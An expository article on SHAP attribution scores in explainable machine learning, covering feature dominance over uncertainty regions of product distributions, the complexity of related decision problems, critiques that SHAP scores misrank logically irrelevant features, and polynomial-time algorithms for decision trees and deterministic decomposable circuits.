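# Feature dominance: deciding whether one feature's contribution is always at least as large as another's

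## SHAP scores and the classes of decision problems

Explainable machine learning studies how to explain the outputs of trained models. Many of its methods produce attribution scores, which give each feature of an input a number for its share in the model's output on that input. One of the most popular is the SHAP score, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among the members of a team, with features in place of the team members.

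Shapley's rule needs a value for every subset of features, and for a classifier those values depend on how probable the various inputs are. These probabilities are rarely known, so analysts assume them or estimate them from data, and a different estimate can change the features' ranking. One feature dominates another if its score is at least as high under every probability distribution in a given region. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) defined this relation in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* and proved that deciding it is hard even for decision trees, although computing a single score for a decision tree takes only polynomial time.

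### The score of one feature on one input

An entity is an assignment of 0 or 1 to each of n features. A binary classifier M takes an entity as input and outputs 1 or 0; it accepts the entity if the output is 1 and rejects it otherwise. In a product distribution, each feature x is 1 with its own probability p_x, independently of the other features. For example, with three features x, y and z, the entity x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 has probability p_x(1 − p_y)p_z.

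Independence is a strong assumption, and Cifuentes and colleagues see no reason to expect it in the housing data from their experiments. They keep it because computing SHAP scores is already intractable for trivial classifiers under a naive Bayes distribution, where the features depend on one another only through a single common variable.

Now fix an entity e and treat its features as the players in Shapley's game. A coalition S is a set of features, and its worth φ(S) is the expected output of M when the features in S have the values they have in e and the remaining features vary at random. The SHAP score of x is a weighted sum of what x adds to each coalition that does not yet contain it:

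SHAP(M, e, x) = Σ c_|S| · [φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S)], summed over all coalitions S without x,

where |S| is the number of features in S and

c_i = i!(n − i − 1)!/n!.

Suppose the features of e are revealed one at a time, in random order. In i!(n − i − 1)! of the n! orders, the features revealed before x are exactly those of a given coalition of size i, so the weight c_i is the probability of this happening. The SHAP score is therefore the average change in the expected output when x is revealed. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) gives the score both as this average and as the weighted sum. Scores lie between −1 and 1. A high positive score means that the value of x in e pushes the classifier strongly towards acceptance, and a very negative score means that it pushes the classifier towards rejection.

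Cifuentes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a classifier on three features that accepts an entity when at most one of x, y and z is 1. It accepts 000, 001, 010 and 100 (values in the order x, y, z) and rejects the other four. Let e be the all-zero entity, and let p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4. The worths come first:

- With no feature fixed, the four accepted entities have probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 1/16 and 1/16, so φ(∅) = 3/8.
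- With z fixed at 0, M rejects only if x and y are both 1, which has probability 1/4. Hence φ({z}) = 3/4.
- With x fixed at 0, M rejects only if y and z are both 1, which has probability 3/8. Hence φ({x}) = 5/8, and by symmetry φ({y}) = 5/8.
- With two or more features fixed at 0, M is certain to accept and the worth is 1.

For n = 3 the weights are c_0 = 1/3, c_1 = 1/6 and c_2 = 1/3. Computing the score of z then takes four lines.

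| Coalition before z | Worth without z | Worth with z | Gain | Weight | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| x | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| y | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/6 | 1/16 |
| x and y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1/4, so z scores 0.25. The same steps for x give 1/12 + 1/16 + 1/24 = 3/16, or 0.1875, and y has the same score because x and y are interchangeable. The three scores sum to 0.625, which is the difference between the actual output on e (1) and the expected output with nothing fixed (3/8). SHAP scores always sum to this difference, so the total can be used to check the arithmetic.

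If p_z is lowered to 1/4 and nothing else changes, φ(∅) becomes 5/8, φ({x}) and φ({y}) become 7/8, and φ({z}) stays at 3/4. The score of z falls to 1/12, about 0.08, while x and y score 7/48, about 0.15. The order has reversed, though the classifier, the entity and the output are unchanged. Three of the four entities with z = 1 are rejected, so learning that z is 0 changes the expected output a lot when z is usually 1, but only a little when z is usually 0. An analyst who knew only that p_z lies between 1/4 and 3/4 would have no grounds for ranking either z or x above the other.

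### Decision trees and the wider class of circuits

The difficulty of answering a question about a classifier depends on how the classifier is written down. A full table of outputs for n features has 2^n rows, which is 8 for the example above but more than a billion billion for 60 features. Practical classifiers have shorter descriptions, and the hard part is answering questions from the description without expanding it into the full table.

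A decision tree is one such description. Each inner node tests a feature and has one branch for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Each leaf gives an output, and no path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice. For the three-feature classifier, a tree can test x first and then y. If both are 0 it accepts, and if both are 1 it rejects, in either case without testing z. If exactly one of them is 1, it tests z and accepts when z is 0. Under a product distribution, the expected output is easy to compute from such a tree by multiplying the probabilities along each path to an accepting leaf and adding up the products. With p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4 this gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, which is the φ(∅) found above.

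Boolean circuits are more general. A circuit passes the feature values through AND, OR and NOT gates until one last gate yields the output. Two restrictions keep a circuit manageable:

- It is deterministic if no entity ever makes two inputs of the same OR gate true at once.
- It is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate draw on separate sets of features.

Together these properties let us compute probabilities from the bottom of the circuit up, adding those of mutually exclusive alternatives and multiplying those of independent conditions. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a classifier for conference papers. Its top AND gate is decomposable because it joins "follows guidelines" to a part that depends only on three other features. Its OR gate is deterministic because one input requires a deep theoretical result and the other is false whenever there is one.

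Every decision tree can be converted into a circuit of this kind in linear time. Working up from the leaves, the conversion replaces each node that tests x with the expression "(x is 0 and the circuit for the 0-branch accepts) or (x is 1 and the circuit for the 1-branch accepts)". The OR is deterministic because x cannot be both 0 and 1. The ANDs are decomposable because the tree never tests x again further down. A method that is fast for these circuits is therefore also fast for trees, and a proof that a question is hard for trees also applies to the circuits. Converting a circuit into a tree can take exponential time, because some deterministic and decomposable circuits are exponentially smaller than any decision tree for the same classifier.

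### P, NP, coNP and #P

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs. Complexity theorists measure how many steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of the input's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the convention that a problem is feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial. P is the class of such problems. Exponential functions grow much faster than polynomials. At n = 60, n² is 3,600, while 2^n is about a billion billion, the size of the full table. A question about a largest or smallest value becomes a decision problem when it is given a threshold, as in "is the highest score at least q?".

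One formula can serve for all four classes. The three-feature classifier is also the formula

(not x or not y) and (not x or not z) and (not y or not z),

which is true exactly when no two features are 1 together.

Deciding whether a given entity makes a given formula true is in P, because we can substitute the entity's values into the formula and evaluate it. For the entity 011, the last bracket is false, so the answer is no.

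The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any entity makes a given formula true. Trying all entities takes up to 2^n rounds, but anyone who finds a suitable entity can quickly prove that the answer is "yes" by naming it, as with 000 for the formula above. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. NP contains P. Most theorists believe that NP is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it, and every statement below about intractability depends on that conjecture.

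If the question is instead whether every entity makes the formula true, one counterexample, such as 011, is enough to prove a "no", but there may be no better way to prove a "yes" than going through the whole table. This problem belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Gaspers (2019), in *NP-completeness*, defines a problem as being in coNP if its complement, the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, is in NP.

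The last question is how many entities make the formula true, and here the answer is four. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of such counting problems, in which the task is to count the short proofs rather than just find one. Counting is at least as hard as answering either earlier question, because the count answers both. Some entity makes the formula true if the count is above 0, and all of them do if it is 2^n.

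### Reductions

Nobody knows how to prove outright that satisfiability has no polynomial algorithm. What theorists can prove is that one problem is at least as hard as another, and the tool for this is the reduction: a polynomial-time translation of one problem's instances into instances of another, such that the answer stays the same. If A reduces to B, then a fast algorithm for B also solves A, by translating first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Satisfiability is NP-complete. To prove a new problem NP-hard it is therefore enough to reduce satisfiability, or any other NP-complete problem, to the new one. (The direction is easy to get backwards. A reduction from the new problem to satisfiability would show only that the new problem is no harder.)

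For example, deciding whether a feature w can ever change the output of a formula is NP-complete. To show that it is NP-hard, we can take any formula F that does not mention w and build the formula "F and w". This new formula is false when w is 0 and has the same value as F when w is 1, so w can change its output exactly if some entity makes F true. A fast test for the influence of w would therefore be a fast test for satisfiability. The problem is also in NP, because an entity on which flipping w changes the output is a short proof that w has influence. Deciding whether w never changes the output is coNP-complete, because the yes and no answers are swapped.

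For a decision tree, the question about w is in P. An algorithm only has to look for two leaves with different outputs whose paths disagree on no feature except possibly w, where one path allows w = 0 and the other allows w = 1. The number of pairs to check is at most the square of the number of leaves. Hardness therefore depends on both the question and how the classifier is represented. It also describes the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would make P equal to NP, but many instances of such problems are easy.

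For counting problems, Arenas and colleagues use a looser kind of reduction, the Turing reduction, which can call a solver for the second problem several times and compute with the results.

### Explanation questions as computational problems

The practice of stating explanation questions in this form owes much to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). To formalize the common claim that decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, Barceló and colleagues compared the complexity of answering the same "explainability queries" about each. Three of the queries can be answered in polynomial time for trees but are hard for networks. Deciding whether changing at most k features would change the output is NP-complete for networks. Deciding whether a given part of the input is a sufficient reason, meaning that the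 output stays the same whatever the other features are, is coNP-complete; an example of a sufficient reason is a paper's length and font size, if a journal rejects the paper for these regardless of content. Counting the accepted inputs that agree with a partial input is #P-complete. Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete even for trees. Barceló and colleagues credit several of these queries to earlier work on knowledge compilation, the study of tractable ways to represent Boolean functions, and they do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

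The sufficient-reason query is a "for all" question, and it is in coNP because a "no" answer can be proved with one way of filling in the other features that changes the output. Dominance is also a "for all" question, and a "no" answer can be proved with one distribution under which the second feature's score is larger than the first's. But membership in coNP is harder to show for dominance. An entity is a string of n bits, so a counterexample to a sufficient reason is always short. A counterexample to dominance is a distribution, given as a list of n probabilities. A region usually contains infinitely many distributions, and nothing in the definition rules out that the only counterexamples have probabilities too long to write down. Cifuentes and colleagues note this obstacle for all the region-wide questions they study. Checking a counterexample also requires computing both features' scores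 at that distribution in polynomial time.

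## Ways of stating that one feature contributes more than another

The claim "x contributes more than z" is ambiguous until we say which distributions it covers. An analyst who trusts a single distribution can compare the two features' scores under it. An analyst who knows only a range of distributions can ask whether the lowest score of x is above the highest score of z, or whether x scores at least as high as z under each distribution, which is a weaker requirement. Each comparison can use either the scores or their absolute values. The differences between these comparisons are easier to see once the score is written as a formula in the unknown probabilities.

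### The SHAP polynomial

The earlier classifier accepts when at most one of x, y and z is 1. For the same all-zero entity, but with p_x, p_y and p_z now unknown, revealing that z is 0 raises the expected output by the probability that a 1 in z would have caused a rejection.

- With nothing else revealed, z decides the output when exactly one of x and y is 1. The gain is p_z(p_x + p_y − 2p_x p_y).
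- With x already revealed, z matters only if y is 1, so the gain is p_y p_z. With y already revealed it is p_x p_z.
- With both revealed, M accepts whatever z is, and the gain is 0.

The weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 turn these gains into

SHAP(M, e, z) = p_z(3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)/6.

Cifuentes and colleagues call such a function the SHAP polynomial of the feature. When p_x = p_y = 1/2, the polynomial for z equals 1/4 at p_z = 3/4 and 1/12 at p_z = 1/4, the two values found earlier. The classifier is symmetric in its features, so swapping x and z gives the score of x, which is p_x(3p_y + 3p_z − 4p_y p_z)/6, and swapping y and z gives the score of y.

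No probability appears squared in these formulas, and the same holds for every classifier. The worth of a coalition is a sum over accepted entities, and each term is a product with one factor, p or 1 − p, for each feature outside the coalition. Adding such sums with fixed weights cannot create a square. Such a polynomial is multilinear, meaning that the score changes linearly with any one probability when the others are fixed.

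The formula for z starts with the factor p_z because revealing a feature can change the expected output only if the feature might have had its other value. For the same reason, the SHAP polynomial of any feature is the probability that the feature differs from its value in e, multiplied by an expression that involves only the other features' probabilities. A feature's own probability therefore affects the size of its score but can never turn a positive score into a negative one.

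### From one distribution to a region

For a single known distribution, each feature's score is a number, so any two features can be compared, but the ranking holds only for that distribution. Practical software usually approximates the scores, which adds error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the popular SHAP software with exact scores on 3,200 entities from six datasets, using the uniform distribution for both. The software ordered every pair of features correctly for only 113 entities, about 3.5%. The comparisons below all concern exact scores.

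To allow for an unknown distribution, Cifuentes and colleagues let each probability range over an interval of its own, such as a confidence interval from a sample. The resulting box is the uncertainty region. Every combination of values from the intervals belongs to it, including those in which all the estimates are wrong in the most inconvenient direction at once. Two regions for the three-feature classifier come from their paper:

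- Region A has p_x = 1/2, p_y between 1/2 and 1, and p_z between 0 and 1/2.
- Region B has p_x between 1/3 and 1/2, p_y = 1, and p_z between 1/3 and 2/3.

The SHAP interval of a feature runs from its lowest to its highest score in the region. Cifuentes and colleagues propose several uses for it. A short interval suggests that the score is robust to errors in the distribution, and an interval with both positive and negative values shows that the direction of the feature's effect is uncertain. Intervals can also help rank features. If the lowest score of x is at least the highest score of z, then x scores at least as high as z, whichever distribution in the region is the true one.

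This test fails in region A. Cifuentes and colleagues give the interval of z as 0 to 5/24. They do not give one for x, but its polynomial yields 1/8 to 1/4, so the two intervals overlap between 1/8 and 5/24. Computing both scores at the four corners of the region shows that x and z can still be ranked. The corners are enough because a multilinear polynomial reaches its extreme values over a box at the corners.

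| p_y | p_z | Score of x | Score of z | x minus z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 0 |

When z reaches its highest score, x has the same score, and when x is at its lowest, z is at 0. The intervals overlap because they don't show which scores occur together.

Subtracting the polynomials before looking for extreme values preserves that information. Most of the terms cancel, and the difference polynomial is

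score of z − score of x = p_y(p_z − p_x)/2.

The sign of the difference depends only on which of p_z and p_x is larger. In region A, p_z never exceeds p_x, so the difference is never positive and x dominates z. For this classifier and entity, if y can be 1, the feature whose value of 0 is less likely has the higher score.

Region B contains every possible outcome of such a comparison. The interval of z again comes from Cifuentes and colleagues, and the other entries follow from the polynomials.

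| Feature | Lowest score in region B | Highest score in region B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 7/54 (0.130) | 2/9 (0.222) |
| y | 7/27 (0.259) | 13/36 (0.361) |
| z | 5/36 (0.139) | 8/27 (0.296) |

The interval of y lies entirely above that of x, so y dominates x. The intervals of y and z overlap, but y minus z is p_x(1 − p_z)/2, which lies between 1/18 and 1/6, so y also dominates z. Neither z nor x dominates the other, because z minus x is (p_z − p_x)/2, which ranges from −1/12 to 1/6.

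Separated intervals are thus sufficient for dominance but not necessary. They show that x's score under any distribution in the region is at least as high as z's score under any other. This stronger claim would be useful if the two scores came from different populations. If there is one population with an unknown distribution, both features face the same probabilities, so dominance is enough to rank them. The two tests gave different results for one entity in the Californian housing data, where Cifuentes and colleagues found that the median age of the housing dominated longitude, latitude and population, although its interval overlapped with all three of theirs.

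Dominance allows ties. In region A the scores of x and z are equal whenever p_z = 1/2, and x still dominates z because the definition requires only "at least as high". Every feature dominates itself, and two features dominate each other if their scores are equal throughout the region. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Dominance is therefore a partial order once we group features with identical scores, and it may leave pairs such as x and z in region B unranked. Shrinking the region never removes a dominance relation, but it can create new ones. At a single point, which is the case of an analyst who knows the distribution, all pairs are comparable.

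### The five region queries

Cifuentes and colleagues turn these ideas into five decision problems. Each takes as input a classifier M, an entity e and a region, which is given by the rational endpoints of its intervals.

| Query | Further input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| FEATURE-DOMINANCE | features x and y | Is the score of x at least that of y at every point of the region? |
| REGION-MAX-SHAP | feature x, rational number q | Does x score q or more at some point? |
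| REGION-MIN-SHAP | feature x, rational number q | Does x score q or less at some point? |
| REGION-AMBIGUITY | feature x | Is the score of x positive at one point and negative at another? |
| REGION-IRRELEVANCY | feature x | Is the score of x equal to 0 at some point? |

FEATURE-DOMINANCE is the only query about all points of the region. A "no" means that y scores higher than x somewhere in the region, possibly only at a single corner, so it does not imply that y dominates x. To distinguish the four possible relations (only x dominates, only y dominates, both do, or neither does), we have to run the query in both directions.

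Varying the threshold q in REGION-MAX-SHAP and REGION-MIN-SHAP locates the ends of a feature's SHAP interval. Together, the two problems can also show that the intervals of two features, x and z, don't overlap. If z never has a score of q or more and x never has a score of q or less, then z's interval lies entirely below q and x's lies entirely above it.

The last two queries concern the sign of one score, and another classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva illustrates them. It has a selector s and two further features t and u. If s is 1 the output is the value of t, and if s is 0 the output is the value of u. Let e be the entity in which all three are 1, so that M accepts it. Revealing s = 1 first changes the expected output by (1 − p_s)(p_t − p_u). If t is already known to be 1, the change is (1 − p_s)(1 − p_u), and if u is already known to be 1, it is −(1 − p_s)(1 − p_t). With both known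 there is no change. The weighted sum is

SHAP(M, e, s) = (1 − p_s)(p_t − p_u)/2.

With p_s = 1/2 and the other two probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the score ranges from −1/8 to 1/8, so s is ambiguous. The selector directs the classifier to t, which makes acceptance more likely only if t is 1 more often than u is.

If a feature is ambiguous, the answer to REGION-IRRELEVANCY is also "yes", because the feature's score cannot change from positive to negative without passing through 0. The converse is not always true. For example, in region A the score of z is 0 when p_z = 0 and is never negative, so the answer is "yes" for REGION-IRRELEVANCY but "no" for REGION-AMBIGUITY. The name REGION-IRRELEVANCY can be misleading, since one point with score 0 is enough for a "yes" even if the feature has a large score everywhere else.

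### Signed scores and absolute values

Dominance compares signed scores, so "more" means more towards acceptance. A feature with score 0 dominates one whose score is always −0.4, even though the second has the larger effect. For a rejected entity, the features that did most to bring about the output are those with the lowest scores. This case needs no new definition, because swapping the classifier's outputs 0 and 1 reverses the sign of every score. Thus x dominates y for the original classifier exactly when y dominates x for the reversed one.

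To compare the sizes of two effects regardless of direction, we can instead ask whether |score of x| ≥ |score of y| throughout the region. If neither feature is ambiguous, we can again use a multilinear polynomial to find the answer. If neither score is ever negative, the question is whether x dominates y, and if neither is ever positive, it is whether y dominates x. If x's score is never negative and y's is never positive, the question is whether the sum of their scores is ever negative.

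Checking the corners is no longer enough when a feature is ambiguous. In the selector example, fix p_s = 1/2 and p_u = 4/5 and let p_t range from 0 to 1. The score of u is always 1/20, while the score of s is (p_t − 4/5)/4. The score of s is −1/5 at the corner p_t = 0 and 1/20 at p_t = 1, so its absolute value is at least that of u at both corners. But at p_t = 4/5 the score of s is 0. Checking only the corners would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that s always has at least as large an effect as u. This is a good technical reason to define dominance by signed scores, though not every analyst will want the signed comparison.

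### Logically irrelevant features with high scores

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva dispute an assumption behind every definition so far, that the SHAP score measures something worth comparing. They use a logical standard based on the sufficient reasons introduced earlier, the sets of features whose values fix the output. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the output on e if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. In the three-feature classifier, any two zeros guarantee acceptance, so x, y and z are all relevant and none is necessary.

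Huang and Marques-Silva looked for Boolean functions in which the scores conflict with this classification. A conflict occurs when an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score or a larger absolute score than a relevant feature, or when a relevant feature scores 0. The selector classifier gives two examples under the uniform distribution. When s, t and u are all 1, the minimal sufficient reasons are {s, t} and {t, u}, so s is relevant, but its score is 0. When s = 1, t = 0 and u = 1, the classifier rejects because of s and t alone, so u is irrelevant, but its score is 1/8.

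The polynomials show how these two cases differ. The zero score for s depends on t and u being equally likely to be 1, so it becomes nonzero when p_t and p_u differ (unless s is always 1). In the second case, u scores (1 − p_s)(1 − p_u)/2, which is positive for every distribution in which s and u each have some chance of being 0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a stronger example. A classifier on four features a, b, c and d accepts when d is 1 and exactly two of a, b and c are 1. It rejects the entity 1111 because a, b and c are all 1. The only minimal sufficient reason is {a, b, c}, because fixing those three values makes the output 0 whatever d is, while leaving any one of them free allows an accepted entity. So a, b and c are necessary, and d is irrelevant.

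Under the uniform distribution, revealing d = 1 doubles the chance of acceptance, because acceptance requires d = 1, which has probability 1/2 before d is revealed. The gain therefore equals half the probability that exactly two of a, b and c are 1, given what is already known about them.

| Number of a, b, c already revealed | Coalitions | Weight of each | Chance that exactly two are 1 | Gain from d | Contribution |
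|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 3/64 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total for d is 11/64, or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to the output minus the expected output, 0 − 3/16 = −3/16, so a, b and c total −23/64. By symmetry, each gets −23/192, or about −0.12. The irrelevant feature d therefore has a higher score than each of the necessary features a, b and c, and a larger absolute score.

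Uncertainty about the distribution is not to blame. The score of d is 1 − p_d times a weighted sum of probabilities, so it is never negative. Expanding the score of a for arbitrary probabilities gives

−(1 − p_a)[(1 + p_b + p_c)(1 − p_d) + p_b p_c(3 + 9p_d)]/12,

which is never positive, and the same is true of b and c. Hence d dominates a, b and c over the region that contains every product distribution. No amount of further data about the population would reverse that verdict.

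Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such disagreements occur for Boolean functions with arbitrarily many features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every n of at least 3, some Boolean function of n features has an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, and that for every odd n of at least 3, some function has a relevant feature with score 0. The problem is therefore not limited to tiny examples, but these results give little indication of how common it is among trained classifiers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments that also found misleading scores for publicly available classifiers.

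### Replies to the criticism

One reply is to use the signs of the scores and rank features by how far they support the actual output. The classifier rejects 1111, and the negative scores of a, b and c correctly indicate that they push towards rejection, while d pushes the other way. This ranking therefore puts the three necessary features first and d last. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) considers this reading for a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score, and rejects it, arguing that the feature plays no role in either fixing or changing the output.

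That rebuttal assumes that having a role means belonging to a minimal set. The positive score of d does reflect a real effect, since learning that d is 1 raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. But the appeal to signs does not work in general. In the selector example with all features equal to 1, the classifier accepts, so there is no sign to reverse. If p_t is below p_u throughout the region and s is sometimes 0, the relevant feature s has a negative score everywhere, so a fourth feature that the classifier ignores would dominate s with a score of 0.

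*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* considers two more objections. The first is to the definition of relevancy. The paper replies that the definition follows one used in the logical study of abduction since the 1990s, but this precedent does not prove that an explanation score must agree with the definition. The second is that Shapley's rule can take different inputs, such as a worth that fills in the missing features from a fixed baseline entity instead of averaging over a distribution. The paper leaves baselines to future work, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) later argue in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that a well-known baseline version is also misleading.

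A more basic defence is that Shapley's definition guarantees a score of 0 only to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. The table shows that feature d adds something to several coalitions, so its positive score is consistent with the definition. A feature can change the average output, which is what SHAP scores measure, without ever being the feature that makes a set sufficient to guarantee the output. The counterexamples refute only the common reading of a SHAP score as the feature's importance for the output in the logical sense.

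### Scores that respect relevancy

Létoffé and colleagues locate the fault in the worth of a coalition and keep Shapley's rule. Their example is a model with numerical outputs and two features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 1, and otherwise −1/2 or 3/2, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. On the entity 11 the first feature alone fixes the output, but it scores 0, because revealing it first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 and revealing it second lowers it from 5/4 to 1. The irrelevant second feature scores 1/4. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same, which would make 3/2 and 1 count as equal. The example needs a smaller tolerance.)

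They propose two kinds of replacement. The milder one replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output on e and with 0 otherwise, then averages as before. Létoffé and colleagues tested a version of the SHAP software with this change on 112 entities across six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples. The original software gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 43 of the entities, and the modified software did so for none. However, the trees all had more than two possible outputs. For a binary classifier, the change leaves an accepted entity's scores the same and reverses the signs of a rejected entity's scores, so the absolute scores in the example with a, b, c and d stay in the wrong order.

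The more radical replacement gives a coalition a worth of 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is the probability that it completes a sufficient reason when the features are revealed in random order. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, a, b and c each score 1/3 and d scores 0.

This version also removes the uncertainty about the distribution, because whether a set of features guarantees the output does not depend on how probable the other inputs are, as long as all of them are possible. Deciding dominance over a region would then only require comparing two fixed numbers, with no SHAP intervals to compute. However, the score can no longer reflect the population. For the three-feature classifier, it gives x, y and z a score of 1/3 each whether a 0 in z is rare or almost universal, whereas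 the original score depends on how common that 0 is. The new scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for deterministic and decomposable circuits, for which the original scores take polynomial time.

Huang and Marques-Silva earlier suggested listing all minimal sufficient reasons and ranking features by how often they occur in it, giving smaller reasons more weight. Irrelevant features again score 0, but the list can be exponentially long.

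### What a "yes" to dominance is worth

A "yes" to FEATURE-DOMINANCE means that, under every distribution in the region, revealing x raises the expected output at least as much as revealing y, averaged over the orders in which features can be revealed. The ranking therefore holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the true distribution lies in the region. But the SHAP score may still be the wrong measure for the analyst's purpose. An analyst who wants to know which features guarantee the output would do better to look for sufficient reasons directly.

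Logical irrelevancy is defined for one entity at a time, so a feature that is irrelevant for one entity may still affect the classifier's output on another. A dummy feature never changes the output on any entity. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves that a feature is necessary for the output on an entity exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output. It also proves that a feature that is relevant for some entity is necessary for some entity, though possibly a different one. The dummy features are therefore those that are irrelevant for every entity.

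Feature d is irrelevant on 1111 but necessary on 1101, which the classifier accepts but would reject if d were 0, so d is not a dummy. A dummy scores 0 on every entity under every distribution, whereas a feature that is irrelevant on an entity can still score well above 0 on that entity.

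## What one score, one comparison and a comparison over a region cost

A dominance query compares two features over a region that usually contains infinitely many distributions. Its difficulty depends on how hard it is to compute one score at a known distribution and to compare two features there. Both are easy for decision trees, so any difficulty with trees must come from comparing the features across the whole region. For many other classifiers, computing even a single score is intractable.

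### Computing one score

The SHAP score of x is defined as a sum over all 2^(n−1) coalitions without x, where n is the number of features. A coalition's weight depends only on its size, so the score can be computed from the total worth of all coalitions of each size. Arenas and colleagues show how to compute these totals for a deterministic and decomposable circuit without listing the coalitions.

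Setting x to 1 in the circuit, and then to 0, produces two circuits over the other n − 1 features. Let A_k be the total worth of the coalitions of size k in the circuit with x = 1, and let B_k be the same total in the circuit with x = 0. Then

SHAP(M, e, x) = (e(x) − p_x) · Σ c_k (A_k − B_k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1,

where e(x) is the value of x in e and the c_k are the usual weights.

To find the totals, the algorithm works up from the bottom of the circuit and gives each gate a list of numbers. Entry k, counting from 0, is a sum over all ways of choosing k of the features below the gate. Each term is the gate's expected output when the chosen features have their values from e.

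- A single feature y has the list p_y, e(y).
- For a NOT gate with m features below it, subtract each entry of the input's list from the number of ways to choose k features out of m.
- For an AND gate, multiply the two lists like the coefficients of two polynomials. This is correct because decomposability makes the inputs independent.
- For an OR gate, add the two lists, which is correct because determinism makes the inputs mutually exclusive. If an input lacks a feature that the other has, multiply its list by the list 1, 1 first, since revealing a feature that the input ignores has no effect on it.

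One possible test is to compute the score of z for the all-zero entity, with p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4. The test uses the three-feature classifier, which accepts when at most one of x, y and z is 1.

With z = 1, the classifier accepts if x and y are both 0. "Not x" and "not y" each have the list 1/2, 1, and multiplying the two lists gives 1/4, 1, 1. With z = 0, the classifier accepts if x is 0, or if x is 1 and y is 0. The list for "not x", extended to cover y, is 1/2, 3/2, 1. The list for "x and not y" is 1/4, 1/2, 0, and the sum of these two lists is 3/4, 2, 1. The differences A_k − B_k are therefore −1/2, −1 and 0. Their weighted sum, with weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, is −1/3. Multiplying this by 0 − 3/4 gives 1/4, which matches the score found earlier from the definition.

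If each arithmetic operation counts as one step, the running time is proportional to the size of the circuit times n². Every decision tree converts into such a circuit in linear time, so the result covers trees too, and Arenas and colleagues extend it to features with more than two values. The result also applies to any classifier that can be compiled into such a circuit. Researchers have done this for some neural networks with binary weights, although the compilation can take a lot of computation.

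### Scores and expected outputs

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, under product distributions, computing a model's SHAP scores is as hard as computing its expected output, up to polynomial factors. This holds for every model whose output on a given input is easy to compute, including models with numerical outputs.

One half of the proof uses the fact that the scores of all features add up to M(e) minus the expected output. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore find the expected output by subtracting their sum from M(e).

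For the other half, suppose that we have a solver for expected outputs and want the total worth v_k of the coalitions of each size k. Choose a positive number r. Independently for each feature, fix its value from e with probability r/(1 + r), and otherwise draw the value at random as before. The result is again a product distribution, so the solver can handle it. With m features, a given coalition of size k is the fixed set with probability r^k/(1 + r)^m. Multiplying the solver's answer by (1 + r)^m therefore gives

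v_0 + r·v_1 + r²·v_2 + … + r^m·v_m.

Repeating this for m + 1 different values of r gives m + 1 linear equations that uniquely determine the totals. In the example above, for the circuit with z = 1, setting r = 1 makes each of x and y 0 with probability 3/4. The expected output is therefore 9/16, and four times that is 9/4, the sum of the list 1/4, 1, 1.

A similar result holds for databases. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes how to score each row of a database by its contribution to the answer to a yes-or-no query. Computing these scores reduces to computing the probability that the answer is "yes" when each row is present independently with its own probability.

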